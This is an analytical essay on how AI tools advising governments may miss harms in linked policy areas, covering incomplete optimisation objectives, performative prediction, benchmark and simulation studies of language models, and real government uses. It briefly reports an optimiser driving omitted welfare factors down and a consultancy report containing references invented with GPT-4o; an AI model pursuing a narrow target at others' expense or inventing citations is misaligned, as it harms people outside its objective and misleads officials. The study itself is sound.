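Their main theorem is that continued optimisation will eventually push welfare to or below any given level, however low, provided that two conditions hold.

**Large enough changes must be either impossible or bad.** For any level of welfare, the set of possible states that reach it must be compact (closed and bounded). Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition. By contrast, if welfare were f + w + l, an extra unit of food would always make up for a lost unit of water, and welfare would stay at 30 however lopsided the mix became.

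**Welfare ends up below its starting level only if something the objective omits can fall far enough.** If a law guaranteed at least 8 units each of water and livelihoods, the optimiser would have to stop at 14 units of food. Welfare would then be 6.80, which is below the best possible level but above where the country started.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective or switches the system off. A ministry that notices empty wells might do either, so the result shows the risk of leaving an incomplete target in place for a long time. It doesn't imply that every incomplete target does net harm.

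Nothing in the proof is specific to AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts, since both must turn their real aims into terms that someone can implement. An official whose bonus depends on tonnes of grain has the same incomplete objective as the optimiser. AI could still make the outcome worse by pursuing that objective more thoroughly. A human planner might run out of ideas at 12 units of food, where welfare is still above its starting level, while a better optimiser might find ways to reach 20.

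This reasoning applies less directly to a language model that answers a single question, because it isn't reallocating the country's resources to raise a score. The reasoning would apply if a government gave the model a harvest target and let it adjust subsidies and water allocations month after month.

### Data recorded before the change

A tool can include every relevant outcome and still miss an effect because its data come from before the intervention. Suppose a forecaster has records of the model lake described earlier, but only at inflows of 0.04 and 0.045. Extending a straight line through those two points to an inflow of 0.05 gives phosphorus of 0.24, but the lake's phosphorus ends near 2.04. The records contain no sign of the threshold because the lake had never crossed it.

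Acting on a forecast can make the records obsolete. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the outcome it was supposed to predict. In their example, a bank thinks an applicant may default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Developers usually build a predictive model by choosing the settings, θ, that give the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues use D(θ) for the pattern of data that appears once people act on the model. The error that matters is then the average over D(θ), so changing the model also changes the data it has to fit.

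For example, suppose onion farmers have been growing 60,000 tonnes a year and selling them at $150 a tonne. The price falls by 50 cents for every extra thousand tonnes. A new tool trained on these records forecasts $150. Farmers trust it and grow a thousand tonnes for every dollar of the forecast price, so they harvest 150,000 tonnes and the price drops to $105. The developer retrains the tool on the new price. It then forecasts $105, farmers plant less, and the price recovers to $127.50. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the price settle at $120.

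If the price had fallen by $1.50 for every extra thousand tonnes, it would have dropped to $15 after the first forecast and risen to $217.50 after the second, with each swing larger than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain mathematical conditions, retraining converges if people's response to the model is weak enough but can fail to converge if it is stronger.

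Even a stable forecast may leave out harm in other policy areas. At $120 a tonne, farmers are growing 120,000 tonnes of onions, twice as much as before. That may require twice as much water, but a tool that predicts onion prices doesn't account for the wells that supply it.

This problem grows with the number of users, since one farmer who follows a forecast has little effect on the market. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "performative power" for a firm's ability to influence a population through its predictions. The wider uptake that Pilditch discusses would give the makers of popular tools more of this power, whether or not they intended to use it.

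Old data can hide benefits as well as harm. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that some borrowers who look risky could repay if a different model led the bank to offer them lower rates. The bank's records can't show this if it has always charged those borrowers high rates. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys methods that researchers are developing to anticipate how people will respond to a model, so the problem isn't inherent in every AI tool.

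Rehak (2025) goes further in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, arguing that projections from social data are true predictions only if the future is exactly like the past. That is too strong, since the best human forecasters do better than chance on political and economic questions. But his comparison between weather and society is useful, because farmers respond to price forecasts, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the rain.

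Human experts also learn from old data. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments used to plan economic policy, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Perdomo and colleagues say that policy researchers have studied this problem well but machine learning researchers had neglected it. A language model may have learned from this literature and can search for recent reports, but neither it nor a human expert can look up the results of a measure that nobody has tried.

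### A question that fixes the frame

Suppose an official asks a language model which seed variety will produce the most grain in the northern provinces over the next ten years. Because the question specifies the outcome, place and period, a helpful reply compares seeds, and a paragraph about fish in a lake might look like a digression. As in Pilditch's pandemic example, the answer seems to fit the question well, which may reassure the official that nothing is missing.

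The question may also have excluded better solutions. Discussing the idea of using AI to end world hunger, Rehak asks whether the options should include cancelling debts, changing trade treaties or redistributing food. Somebody has to decide which options to include before a tool can compare them. Someone who asks the tool about seeds has already made that decision, perhaps without noticing.

Every analysis has to leave something out. Rehak uses the example of a ride-hailing app, whose designers need data on cars, drivers and prices but probably not on drivers' happiness or the type of tyres. A trade union would want the data on happiness, and a repair shop would want the data on tyres. He concludes that no model can include everything, so every model reflects somebody's purpose.

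Linked areas also make the calculation much larger. Pilditch counts the possible states of the world by multiplying the number of values each variable can take. Ten farming variables with ten values each give 10 billion combinations. Adding ten similar variables for water gives 10²⁰, or 10 billion times as many. This explains why people ask narrow questions, but it isn't evidence that machines handle linked areas worse than people do. Human planners can't work through 10²⁰ combinations either, and a specialist can warn about fertiliser in a lake without doing so.

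A human consultant would receive the same narrow question as terms of reference. An experienced consultant might mention the lake anyway, and so might a language model. The narrow question causes harm when the adviser could have raised the effect but treats it as outside the job.

### A fluent answer mistaken for a complete one

People often use the quality of writing as a rough sign of the quality of the work behind it. This makes some sense for human writers, who may have taken as much care over the analysis as over the prose. But a language model can produce polished prose in seconds whether or not its analysis is thorough. Rehak points out that language models usually write in an impeccable style because they learned from well-written texts.

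Rehak goes further and claims that truth is not a relevant criterion for a language model's output. That claim is contested, but the argument about linked areas doesn't depend on it. A plan for new seeds could have correct yields, costs and climate projections and still omit the lake, and a fact-check wouldn't reveal the omission. A section headed "Risks" that covers drought, pests and seed prices might even make the plan seem more complete.

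Pilditch expects that each time the tools' style improves, people will apply them to harder problems and think less checking is necessary. He and Rehak give reasons to expect this kind of overconfidence, but neither measured it in officials making policy.

Officials might accept an incomplete answer even if they do not trust it much. In *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, Levine worries that people will accept AI's answers because the tools respond instantly at low cost and people's own answers are not definitely better. An official with an hour to prepare a briefing may know the answer has gaps and use it anyway.

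### Entanglement and depth of intervention

Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, makes a broader case against current ways of building AI. It is a position paper for ICML, a leading conference on machine learning. She describes five mechanisms by which AI fails on wicked problems:

- **Technical misalignment.** Standard methods assume stable data and fixed goals, which wicked problems don't have.
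- **Narrow framing of value and progress.** Developers measure success by efficiency, accuracy or scale, and these measures can improve while inequality or environmental damage gets worse.
- **Impact blind spots.** Assessments cover the task a system performs but miss indirect and long-term effects.
- **Risk amplification.** Rebound effects and widespread use make the harm larger.
- **Absence of shared direction.** Researchers choose problems that have convenient data and benchmarks. In environmental work, for example, they use many satellite images but neglect soil health, which is harder to observe.

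Technical misalignment and narrow framing largely overlap with old data and omitted outcomes. She also distinguishes between two sources of blind spots, crediting the distinction to Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Some come from *entanglement*, when effects spread into areas the assessment doesn't cover. Others come from *intervention depth*, when a measure improves how a system performs but leaves the cause of the problem in place.

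Pérez-Ortiz gives the example of drones that help farmers spray less pesticide. The drones succeed if they are judged by the amount of chemicals on a field. But few small farmers have access to them, so large farms may gain an advantage and take over more land. The resulting harm to rural livelihoods and crop diversity is a case of entanglement. The drones are also a failure of depth, because they leave in place the practice of growing a single crop over a large area, which is closely tied to heavy pesticide use.

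An adviser who listed every linked area might catch the harm to small farmers but still recommend the drones without asking why the fields need so much pesticide. Rittel and Webber describe this difficulty when they say that a wicked problem can be a symptom of another problem. But solving the deeper problem isn't always better, because persuading a whole region to change its crops could take decades, and drones could reduce poisoning in the meantime.

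Her evidence for risk amplification includes self-driving cars. Studies she cites estimate that automation cuts driving emissions by an average of 21 per cent per vehicle through better fuel economy, but increases the distance that households travel by between 2 and 47 per cent. If the saving applies to every mile, total driving emissions would fall by 19 per cent at the low end of that range and rise by 16 per cent at the high end, with no change if travel rose by about 27 per cent. Another estimate, which includes manufacturing and infrastructure, is that self-driving electric cars produce about 8 per cent more emissions than ordinary electric cars.

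These figures support the general point that efficiency can backfire, but they are about driving systems. A driving system can cause a rebound even if every policy adviser predicted it, so the figures don't show that AI tools advising governments overlook such effects.

### Can anyone test Pérez-Ortiz's hypothesis?

Pérez-Ortiz predicts that, in wicked domains, AI systems that optimise for efficiency or narrow objectives without explicitly considering feedbacks and long-term effects are "more likely to exacerbate systemic instability than to mitigate it". She presents this prediction, her main claim, as a falsifiable hypothesis.

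To test this directly, researchers would need a measure of systemic instability and a fair sample of narrow AI systems, not just the cases that went wrong. They would then have to estimate what would have happened without each system. If most of the systems reduced instability, the hypothesis would be false. Pérez-Ortiz doesn't report such a study.

She instead predicts that systems built on her principles will have measurably different effects from conventional ones, such as smaller rebounds, and says that contrary evidence would falsify her claim. But this mainly tests her remedy. If her systems performed no better than conventional ones, both might be harmful or both harmless. If they performed better, conventional systems might still do more good than harm.

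She also cites a 2020 assessment which found that AI may help with 79 per cent of the targets in the Sustainable Development Goals and hinder 35 per cent. Those figures add up to more than 100, so AI may both help and hinder some targets. The figures are a reason not to assume that harm is the usual result, but they don't refute her hypothesis, because they cover AI in general and don't measure the size of each effect.

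### Are human departments any better?

A claim that AI is *especially* likely to harm linked policy areas needs a comparison. Schön and colleagues argue that AI's environmental risks may be disproportionate because people use the same technology in many sectors, a few models dominate, and the systems are often opaque and unpredictable. But they compare AI with the rest of information technology, so their argument doesn't show that AI tools give worse advice than people.

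Their evidence also limits what they can claim. They reviewed literature without a systematic protocol and interviewed six experts, two for each of three case studies. They say the interviews illustrate their framework and aren't primary evidence. One agricultural expert could "see a world" in which AI supercharges Jevons's paradox. That warning is reasonable but speculative, and even in irrigation the evidence that efficiency increases water withdrawals is disputed.

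Government departments also have narrow scopes. An agriculture ministry has agricultural targets, gets little credit for a clean river, and employs agronomists who may never have studied lakes. A general language model has learned from texts on farming, hydrology, trade and rural poverty, so it can draw on wider knowledge than any one department. Levine asks whether such a model could help with the part of wickedness that comes from having more connected facts than conventional research can handle.

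Levine compares AI to social institutions such as science, law and markets, which also combine contributions from more people than anyone could consult. One of his examples is the computer models that estimate the costs and benefits of climate policy, which draw on more studies than any one person could master, numbering in the thousands. On this view, AI is best compared with other ways of combining human knowledge. Levine suspects that AI's rules for combining it are worse than those of law, democracy or science, but he admits that he is biased.

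A language model's wide knowledge helps only if the model includes the relevant parts in its answer. It may be able to explain exactly how fertiliser ruins a lake, but not mention the lake when an official asks about seeds. The official can easily correct this omission, but only if they know to ask about effects on water. The model can then answer in seconds, whereas asking the river agency might take weeks.

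A specialised optimiser is harder to defend on these grounds. If its designers left out water, users can't add it by asking a follow-up question, and somebody has to rebuild the tool. Its scope is at least easier to inspect, because the objective is written down. A ministry can read the list of variables and see that water is missing, while a language model has no such list for a given answer.

Government departments also have an incentive to defend their own policy areas. The river agency has its own staff, budget and reputation to protect, so it has a reason to object when the agriculture ministry's plan threatens the river. Fishing communities may object too, because their income depends on the fish. A language model can describe these concerns, but it has no similar stake in the river.

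Objections don't always stop a policy. Sri Lanka's president went ahead with the fertiliser ban despite warnings from economists. Rehak argues that the main obstacle to sustainability is power, because people already know enough about deforestation, overfishing and hunger to act. Where he is right, an AI tool that omits a side effect may do little extra harm, because even a complete list may change very little.

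The risk of overlooking effects in linked policy areas depends largely on whether the tool replaces consultation with other agencies. A ministry that drafts a plan with a language model and still consults the river agency loses little and may get an extra warning. If it skips the agency because the draft already has a convincing paragraph about water, the people most likely to notice omissions in that paragraph won't review it.

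## What do tests and real uses of AI show so far?

To judge whether AI advice is worse than human advice, we need to know how well people trace linked effects. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, and people have generally done badly.

### People in charge of simulated communities

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner put volunteers in charge of computer-simulated communities. *The logic of failure* (Dörner, 1990) describes simulations of a small town, ecological and economic systems, and a developing country.

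The best-known simulated town, Lohhausen, had more than 2,000 variables. As mayor for ten simulated years, each participant controlled the town's spending and its watch factory. *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a blog post about the experiment, says that many of the 48 mayors ruined the town, with high unemployment and failing businesses, while others did well. Intelligence tests predicted success poorly.

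Another of Dörner's simulations resembles the crop plan. Participants governed Tanaland, an invented region of Africa with farmers and herders. Many drilled wells, fertilised fields and improved medical care. Food supply and population both rose until the land could no longer feed everyone, and famine followed. Some participants also ordered hunts of the small animals that ate the crops. The insects those animals used to eat then multiplied, and the leopards that had preyed on the animals attacked the cattle.

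Tanaland's rulers had almost unlimited power, so weak central authority can't explain their failures. But they had to govern an unfamiliar place with little time to study it. The famine also depended on how strongly Dörner's team made the simulated population respond to food and medicine. The results show how people handle a system with many hidden links, but not how often real development programmes end in famine.

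### Bathtubs and factories

Dörner's participants may have had too much to keep track of. In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) tested whether people understand much simpler systems. They asked students at MIT's business school to draw how a *stock* (a quantity that builds up or runs down) changes, given the *flows* in and out of it.

In the easiest task, a bathtub starts with 100 litres of water and loses 50 litres a second. The tap adds 75 litres a second for four seconds, then 25 for the next four, and repeats. The water therefore rises steadily to 200 litres, falls back to 100 at the same rate and rises again. Some students were given the same numbers in a story about a company's bank account.

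In the hardest task, a factory's orders jump from 10,000 to 11,000 units a week, but production takes four weeks to adjust, so warehouse stock falls by 4,000 units. To rebuild the stock, the factory has to temporarily produce more than 11,000 units a week, for example 12,000 for four weeks.

| Task | Average score | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Bathtub with constant flows | 77% | 37% did not match the change in the stock to the flows |
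| Bathtub with a steadily changing inflow | 48% | More than half did not show the stock rising and falling at the right times |
| Factory with a delay | 41% | 89% did not make the extra production equal the lost stock |

The scores are averages over several features of each graph. More than half of the students had a first degree in engineering, science, mathematics or computing. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote down the correct equations and then drew a curve unrelated to them.

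The students had about ten minutes and received no pay or grade, so carelessness may explain some of their errors. But researchers have since found similar errors in other groups. Many students drew a stock that copied the shape of the flow. The phosphorus in a lake falls only when the lake loses more than it gains, but an official who made the students' mistake would expect it to fall as soon as farmers use less fertiliser.

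Professionals who use formal models also make large errors. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) cites a 2003 study of transport projects in which about 85 per cent of rail forecasts and half of road forecasts missed actual demand by more than 20 per cent. An AI tool could therefore make serious mistakes and still do no worse than the people it replaces.

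### Can language models draw the links?

A *system map* is a diagram of the variables in a problem and the causal links between them. A causal loop diagram is a system map in which each arrow has a plus or minus sign. A plus means the two variables move in the same direction, so an arrow from rain to grain gets a plus even when both are falling.

Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, tested 11 language models on turning written descriptions into causal diagrams and on following a user's instructions. GPT-4.5 Preview had the best overall score, 92.9 per cent, and o1 translated every description correctly. GPT-4o found all the links but had trouble giving a plus sign to links between variables that were both falling, as human beginners also do.

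Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran a broader test with 53 items. These are the results for four of the models:

| Task (number of items) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a description into a diagram (24) | 24 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Obey rules about the diagram's contents (18) | 15 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| Add to an existing diagram (8) | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
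| Reason about indirect effects (3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total (53) | 47 | 44 | 43 | 40 |

Indirect effects matter most for policy advice, and the models did worst on them. The eight commercial models on Leitch's leaderboard passed 5 of their 24 attempts. But every model got the same three items, so one badly written item could lower every score. A model that would pass half of all such items still has a one in eight chance of failing all three. A diagram also had to match the answer key exactly, so a reasonable alternative counted as a failure.

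The high scores on written descriptions are more reliable, but they measure an easier skill. Each passage described the system, and the model had to convert that description into arrows. The official who asks about seeds hasn't mentioned the lake, so the tool would have to add it unprompted. Leitch found that models had the most trouble when a passage left out an intermediate step in a causal chain, though three of the Gemini models passed every item in that category.

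Another result gives less reason to worry about omissions. When the instructions set a maximum number of links, commercial models added links that did not belong in 33 per cent of cases. Leitch sees this as part of a general tendency to include too much. A model that leaves out the lake when asked about seeds might therefore list too many side effects when asked for a diagram, and an official with 60 possible side effects to check may ignore them all.

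Neither test compared the models with people. Developers have since released newer versions of the commercial models, so the scores are best read as a record of what models could do in 2025 and early 2026.

### Can they manage a shared resource?

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, gives a group of language-model agents a shared resource such as a fishing lake. In the basic version, five agents decide each month how much to catch and then discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes.

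If each agent takes 10 tonnes from a full lake, 50 tonnes remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12 tonnes, or 20 per cent more, 40 remain and grow to 80. A second catch of the same size leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month, the lake runs out before everyone can take 12.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the shared resource, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences. It also cites a 2025 study in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences managed common resources better than short-sighted ones. Some of the weakness may therefore come from how people set up the models.

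Results also depend on how the task is worded. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the small model GPT-4o-mini failed the fishing task but passed one where agents had to remove harmful rubbish. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4-turbo.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let the agents propose rules for the fishery, vote on them and have the simulation enforce them. This raised the chance of all five agents surviving by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but gave no advantage when the lake could not feed everyone.

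Models showed a similar mix of skill and unreliability when they managed a simulated supply chain. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test from the company Andon Labs, they ran a vending-machine business in which orders took days to arrive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance because the model misread a delivery schedule. A ministry would care more about those runs than about the average, because it can't repeat a decision and keep the best result.

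In all these simulations, the agents suffer from their own mistakes. An agent that overfishes, for example, eventually has nothing to catch. In the crop example, the agriculture ministry gets its harvest while somebody else loses the lake. A model that passed all these tests might therefore still overlook harm outside its own policy area.

### Simulated institutions with separate goals

In *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models*, Zeng, Brown and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of conflict. One language-model agent played an agricultural institution that wanted more meat, and another played an environmental institution that wanted more protected land. A farmers' association lobbied for the agricultural side, an environmental charity lobbied for the other, and a legal adviser commented. A higher institution then set the targets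 and split the budget, and a land-use model calculated the effects.

When the agents ran the system alone, the higher institution divided the money almost evenly and set modest targets. Both institutions ended up with large amounts of unspent money. A human observer with expertise in land-use governance thought the agents argued plausibly for their own interests but never had to make a real trade-off.

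The observer then took over the role of researcher and recommended how to divide the budget:

| Phase | Agriculture's recommended share | Agriculture's actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 45% |

In the last phase, the simulated charity objected that "meat production should not come at the expense of the environment" and demanded at least half the budget for conservation. The higher institution largely gave in. This wasn't clearly the better decision, since the environmental institution was meeting its targets and had a growing surplus, while agriculture's surplus was shrinking.

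The experiment suggests that a language model will defend a linked policy area if someone instructs it to. It provides little evidence about whether a model would raise the same objection unprompted, because Zeng and colleagues wrote the conflict into the agents' instructions. The experiment also had only one human user, and they present it as an illustration.

Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agents to represent residents instead of institutions. The agents voted on behalf of communities in Chicago and Houston on 27 transport policies. Each policy set the bus fare, sales tax and charge for drivers at a low, medium or high level. These measures are linked because a higher charge for drivers moves people from cars to buses, which reduces congestion and brings in fares that can pay for better service.

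A conventional travel model was used to estimate those effects, and the agents received the estimates before choosing policies. Their choices mostly reflected priorities similar to those of the policies that ranked highly in the travel model, but the agents put more weight on avoiding taxes. GPT-4o's agents preferred lower taxes and higher driver charges in Houston than in Chicago. Because the agents were given the estimates, the study tests how they weigh linked effects, not whether they can find them.

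The study's benchmark did not come from real voters either. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a comparison of language models with 20 datasets on human behaviour, in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly. A planner who asks simulated farmers whether they would leave the land could get a confident answer that real farmers would not give.

### Why winning a forecasting tournament isn't enough

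In 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which people and AI systems forecast real events. The win is a big change from the 2023 GPT-4 test that Pilditch cited, and makes it hard to argue that AI tools are bad at forecasting in general.

But tournament questions are closed, so someone has to choose them in advance. In 2008 a tournament might have asked how much of their rice Punjab's farmers would plant before 15 June. A forecaster could have answered perfectly without thinking about Delhi's air. To test whether forecasters knew of the link between planting dates and Delhi's air, someone would have had to write a question about November smoke, and that person would already have suspected the problem.

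Tournaments also have trouble scoring forecasts of a policy's effect. Organisers can ask how polluted Delhi will be if Punjab passes the law and if it doesn't, but they can score only the forecast for whichever happens. A forecaster might get that one right and still be badly wrong about how much difference the law makes.

A better test of policy advice would give people and AI tools the same plan, ask both what it might damage, and compare their answers with what happened later. None of the studies above did this. Old cases such as Punjab's would make the test too easy for a language model, because its training data may include accounts of the smoke. Researchers would need to use recent policies and might have to wait years for the results.

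Accurate forecasting is still useful once someone has identified a link. An official who suspects that a new crop will pollute a lake could ask an AI forecaster how likely phosphorus is to pass a certain level within five years.

### How have governments used language models?

One of the best-documented cases comes from a university's emergency planners, who make and carry out policy, though not for a national government. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes more than a year of work with the planners on evacuation plans for a graduation ceremony. The researchers built a simulation with 13,000 language-model agents that moved around, talked to one another and reacted to announcements. The results influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans. Before this project, the researchers knew of no policymakers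 who had made such simulations part of their work.

In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) let five emergency planners change a crowd simulation while it was running. The planners could close an exit, move staff or rewrite an announcement and see how the crowd responded. They noticed weaknesses in their plans that they had missed before. Here an AI tool broadened what its users considered, though five people is a small group and real crowds may behave differently from simulated ones.

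By contrast, Chen (2026) argues in *Human-Simulation Interaction* that people treat language-model simulations as a crystal ball, asking a question and judging the answer when they could vary the conditions to learn which ones matter. Her paper reports no test of its own. The planners who used *WhatIf* did compare many alternatives, but its designers built it for that purpose, and an ordinary chatbot encourages such comparison less.

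Governments have also used language models to write and analyse policy.

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. No harm from this use of AI has been documented. Someone still has to pay for the new meters, but a human could have written the same rule.

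In 2025 the British government tested Consult, a tool that sorts public comments, on responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It reported that the tool identified nearly the same themes as officials. That is encouraging, but a tool could agree closely with officials overall and still miss a rare objection. If 5 out of 2,000 responses warn about a river, a tool that misses only those five gets just 0.25 per cent of the responses wrong.

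**Writing a policy review.** In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to Australia's employment department on a system for penalising welfare recipients. The report contained invented references, and a corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. The department said the false references did not affect the recommendations, and nobody has shown that they harmed another policy area.

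### Farm advice and monsoon forecasts

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. These forecasts can be very useful because a farmer who sows too early may lose the seed in a dry spell. Unlike price forecasts, they don't change the predicted outcome when many farmers act on them.

But the monsoon forecasts may change when farmers harvest. If millions of farmers delay planting because of the same message, they may also harvest later. In Punjab, a delay of about eight days was enough to push more straw burning into November. This effect of the forecasts is possible but undocumented. The forecasts might also spread planting out, because the monsoon reaches different districts on different dates.

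Chatbots such as Digital Green's Farmer.Chat, which is used in India and several African countries, answer farmers' questions about crops and pests. A trial that measures yields and income on users' own farms could show whether the advice helps them, but not whether they are drawing down an aquifer they share with their neighbours. To find that out, researchers would have to compare whole villages with and without the chatbot and measure the water levels in their wells.

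### Navigation apps and self-driving cars

Navigation apps provide a clearer case of harm to people whose interests the tool's objective leaves out. They aren't language models and they advise drivers instead of ministers, but they work like the specialised optimisers described earlier. An app calculates the fastest route for its user without accounting for the peace of residential streets.

In January 2018 Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours. Officials said navigation apps were sending commuters through the town to avoid queues for the bridge. The closures and the complaints that led to them are documented, but it is harder to say how much of the traffic the apps caused, because the bridge was busy anyway and some drivers already knew the short cuts.

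Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the effect of routing apps with a model of the Los Angeles road network in 2016. As more drivers used the apps, average travel times and total distance driven fell, but traffic increased in towns next to the highways. These results suggest that the apps help drivers overall but harm some residents. A city might reasonably keep the apps and protect the worst-affected streets.

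For self-driving cars, the main evidence of side effects still comes from models. The estimate Pérez-Ortiz cites, that household travel would rise by 2 to 47 per cent, comes from a 2019 paper by Morteza Taiebat, Samuel Stolper and Ming Xu. They used an American household survey to estimate how people's driving responds to its cost, including the value of their time. In their central estimate, a 10 per cent fall in that cost increases driving by about 4 per cent. They then calculated what would happen if households owned fully automated cars, which use less fuel and let people do other things while travelling.

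The range is wide because nobody knows how much easier travel will become. Someone who can sleep or work in the car may accept a much longer commute. Taiebat and colleagues found that total energy use could rise, especially among richer households.

This would matter if, for example, an AI tool recommended self-driving cars to a transport ministry but left out the extra travel they would cause.

### Did a chatbot supply the American tariff formula?

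On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs on imports from most countries. The US Trade Representative's office published the formula behind many of the rates:

tariff = trade deficit ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε measures how strongly imports respond to their price, and φ measures how much of a tariff reaches that price. The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports. The government then halved the result. In 2024 the United States imported about $137 billion of goods from Vietnam and had a deficit of about $123 billion, which gives 90 per cent. Halving and rounding that figure gave Vietnam a tariff of 46 per cent.

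Within hours, people on social media found that several chatbots suggested a similar calculation when asked for a simple way to set tariffs that would balance trade. Some concluded that officials had got the formula from a chatbot.

The formula and the chatbots' answers are documented, but the claim that officials used a chatbot is still an allegation. The answers show only that a chatbot could have supplied the formula. Dividing the deficit by imports is also an obvious calculation for anyone who wants to eliminate a trade deficit, so an official could easily have thought of it without help.

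Economists also disputed the numbers in the formula. Some argued that φ should be about 0.945, because most of a tariff reaches the import price. That would cut Vietnam's rate to about 12 per cent. This dispute is about a known quantity, and correcting φ would still leave out the effects on farmers who lose export markets, factories that need imported parts and workers in Vietnam.

Even if an official did ask a chatbot, AI wouldn't have caused all the harm from the tariffs. The president had promised high tariffs during his campaign, so a different formula would probably have had more effect on the rates than on whether he imposed tariffs. To estimate the chatbot's share of the harm, economists would need to know what the government would have done without it.

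### Why damage from AI advice is hard to trace

None of these cases documents a cascade that began with AI advice to a policymaker. The navigation apps come closest to showing harm in a linked area, but they advised drivers, not policymakers, and the evidence covers only traffic on residential streets. The Australian report shows that a language model's errors can reach a ministry, but not that they then caused harm elsewhere.

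Such a cascade could happen without anyone connecting it to AI. The official who asks a chatbot about seeds may not record the conversation, and colleagues may rewrite the answer several times before it reaches a minister. By the time the lake turns murky, the official may have changed jobs and the developer may have withdrawn the model, so nobody could ask it the same question.

Researchers would also have to show that the ministry would have chosen differently without the tool. They know when Punjab's planting law was introduced, can compare Punjab with neighbouring states that didn't adopt it, and have years of satellite data, but they still disagree about how much smoke the law caused. They may not even know which decisions AI advice influenced.

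As an invented example, if officials recorded their use of AI in 20 per cent of harmful cases, someone noticed the damage in a quarter of those, and researchers traced a tenth of those back to the advice, only 0.5 per cent of harmful cases would be documented. Even 100 harmful cases would then be more likely than not to leave no documented example. A lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that AI advice is safe. It is also no evidence that hidden cases exist, because we would see the same lack if AI advice had never caused such damage.

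## How can a recommendation be checked for costs elsewhere?

Researchers may never be able to trace damage back to an AI tool's advice, so the best time to look for it is before a ministry acts. A ministry that has received the crop recommendation could take it through six steps:

1. Make the tool state its assumed scope.
2. Draw a system map with people from the linked areas.
3. Pick out the links that are strong, fast or irreversible.
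4. Model those links together.
5. Compare several options across several possible futures.
6. Introduce the chosen option in stages, with a signal that stops it.

The steps combine remedies from Pilditch and Pérez-Ortiz with older methods from engineering and policy analysis. They would work equally well on a human consultant's recommendation.

### Asking the tool what it left out

A specialised optimiser has a written scope, but an official using a language model has to ask which outcomes, places and years the answer covers, how old the data are, and which policy areas it leaves out. For the seed question, an honest reply would be that the answer covers grain yield and seed cost on farmland in the northern provinces over ten years. The official can then see that the lake and the farmers' incomes are missing.

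But the reply is more generated text, not a record of how the model reached its first answer. If the plan has a paragraph about water, the reply might list water among the factors considered. A better test is to look in the original answer for an estimate, such as the tonnes of phosphorus that would reach the lake each year. If there isn't one, the analysis effectively left out the lake.

Pilditch wants people who use AI for critical decisions to document which model they used, why they chose it and what its limitations are. These records would help researchers trace damage later. He also proposes mandatory warnings on error-prone output. Here, the warning would have to mention the lake specifically. A general warning about mistakes wouldn't help much, because a plan that omits the lake may contain no mistakes.

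### Drawing the map

The map starts with the measure and shows what it uses, releases and displaces, and what people buy and sell because of it. The six channels described earlier, from shared resources to lost livelihoods, can serve as a checklist. People from the river agency, the fishing villages and the grain trade should help draw the map, because they know about links that agronomists may not.

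In a causal loop diagram, a minus sign marks an arrow between variables that move in opposite directions. A closed loop of arrows is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs (or none). If the number is odd, the loop is *balancing*, which means it works against any change.

The crop plan has at least one of each:

- More phosphorus feeds more algae (+), rotting algae leave less oxygen near the lake bed (−), less oxygen makes the mud release more phosphorus (−), and that phosphorus enters the water (+). Two minus signs make this loop reinforcing.
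- A larger harvest lowers the price of grain (−), a lower price leads farmers to plant less (+), and less planting reduces the next harvest (+). One minus sign makes this loop balancing.

The diagram shows where to look, but it doesn't include how strong either loop is or how long it takes, so it can't be used to predict whether the lake will tip.

Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to draw a system map before they build an AI system for a problem like this, and to write down a *theory of change*, an account of how the system's output should lead to the result they want. Her example is AI that detects poachers and plans rangers' patrols. The simple theory is that better detection reduces poaching, which lets the animals recover.

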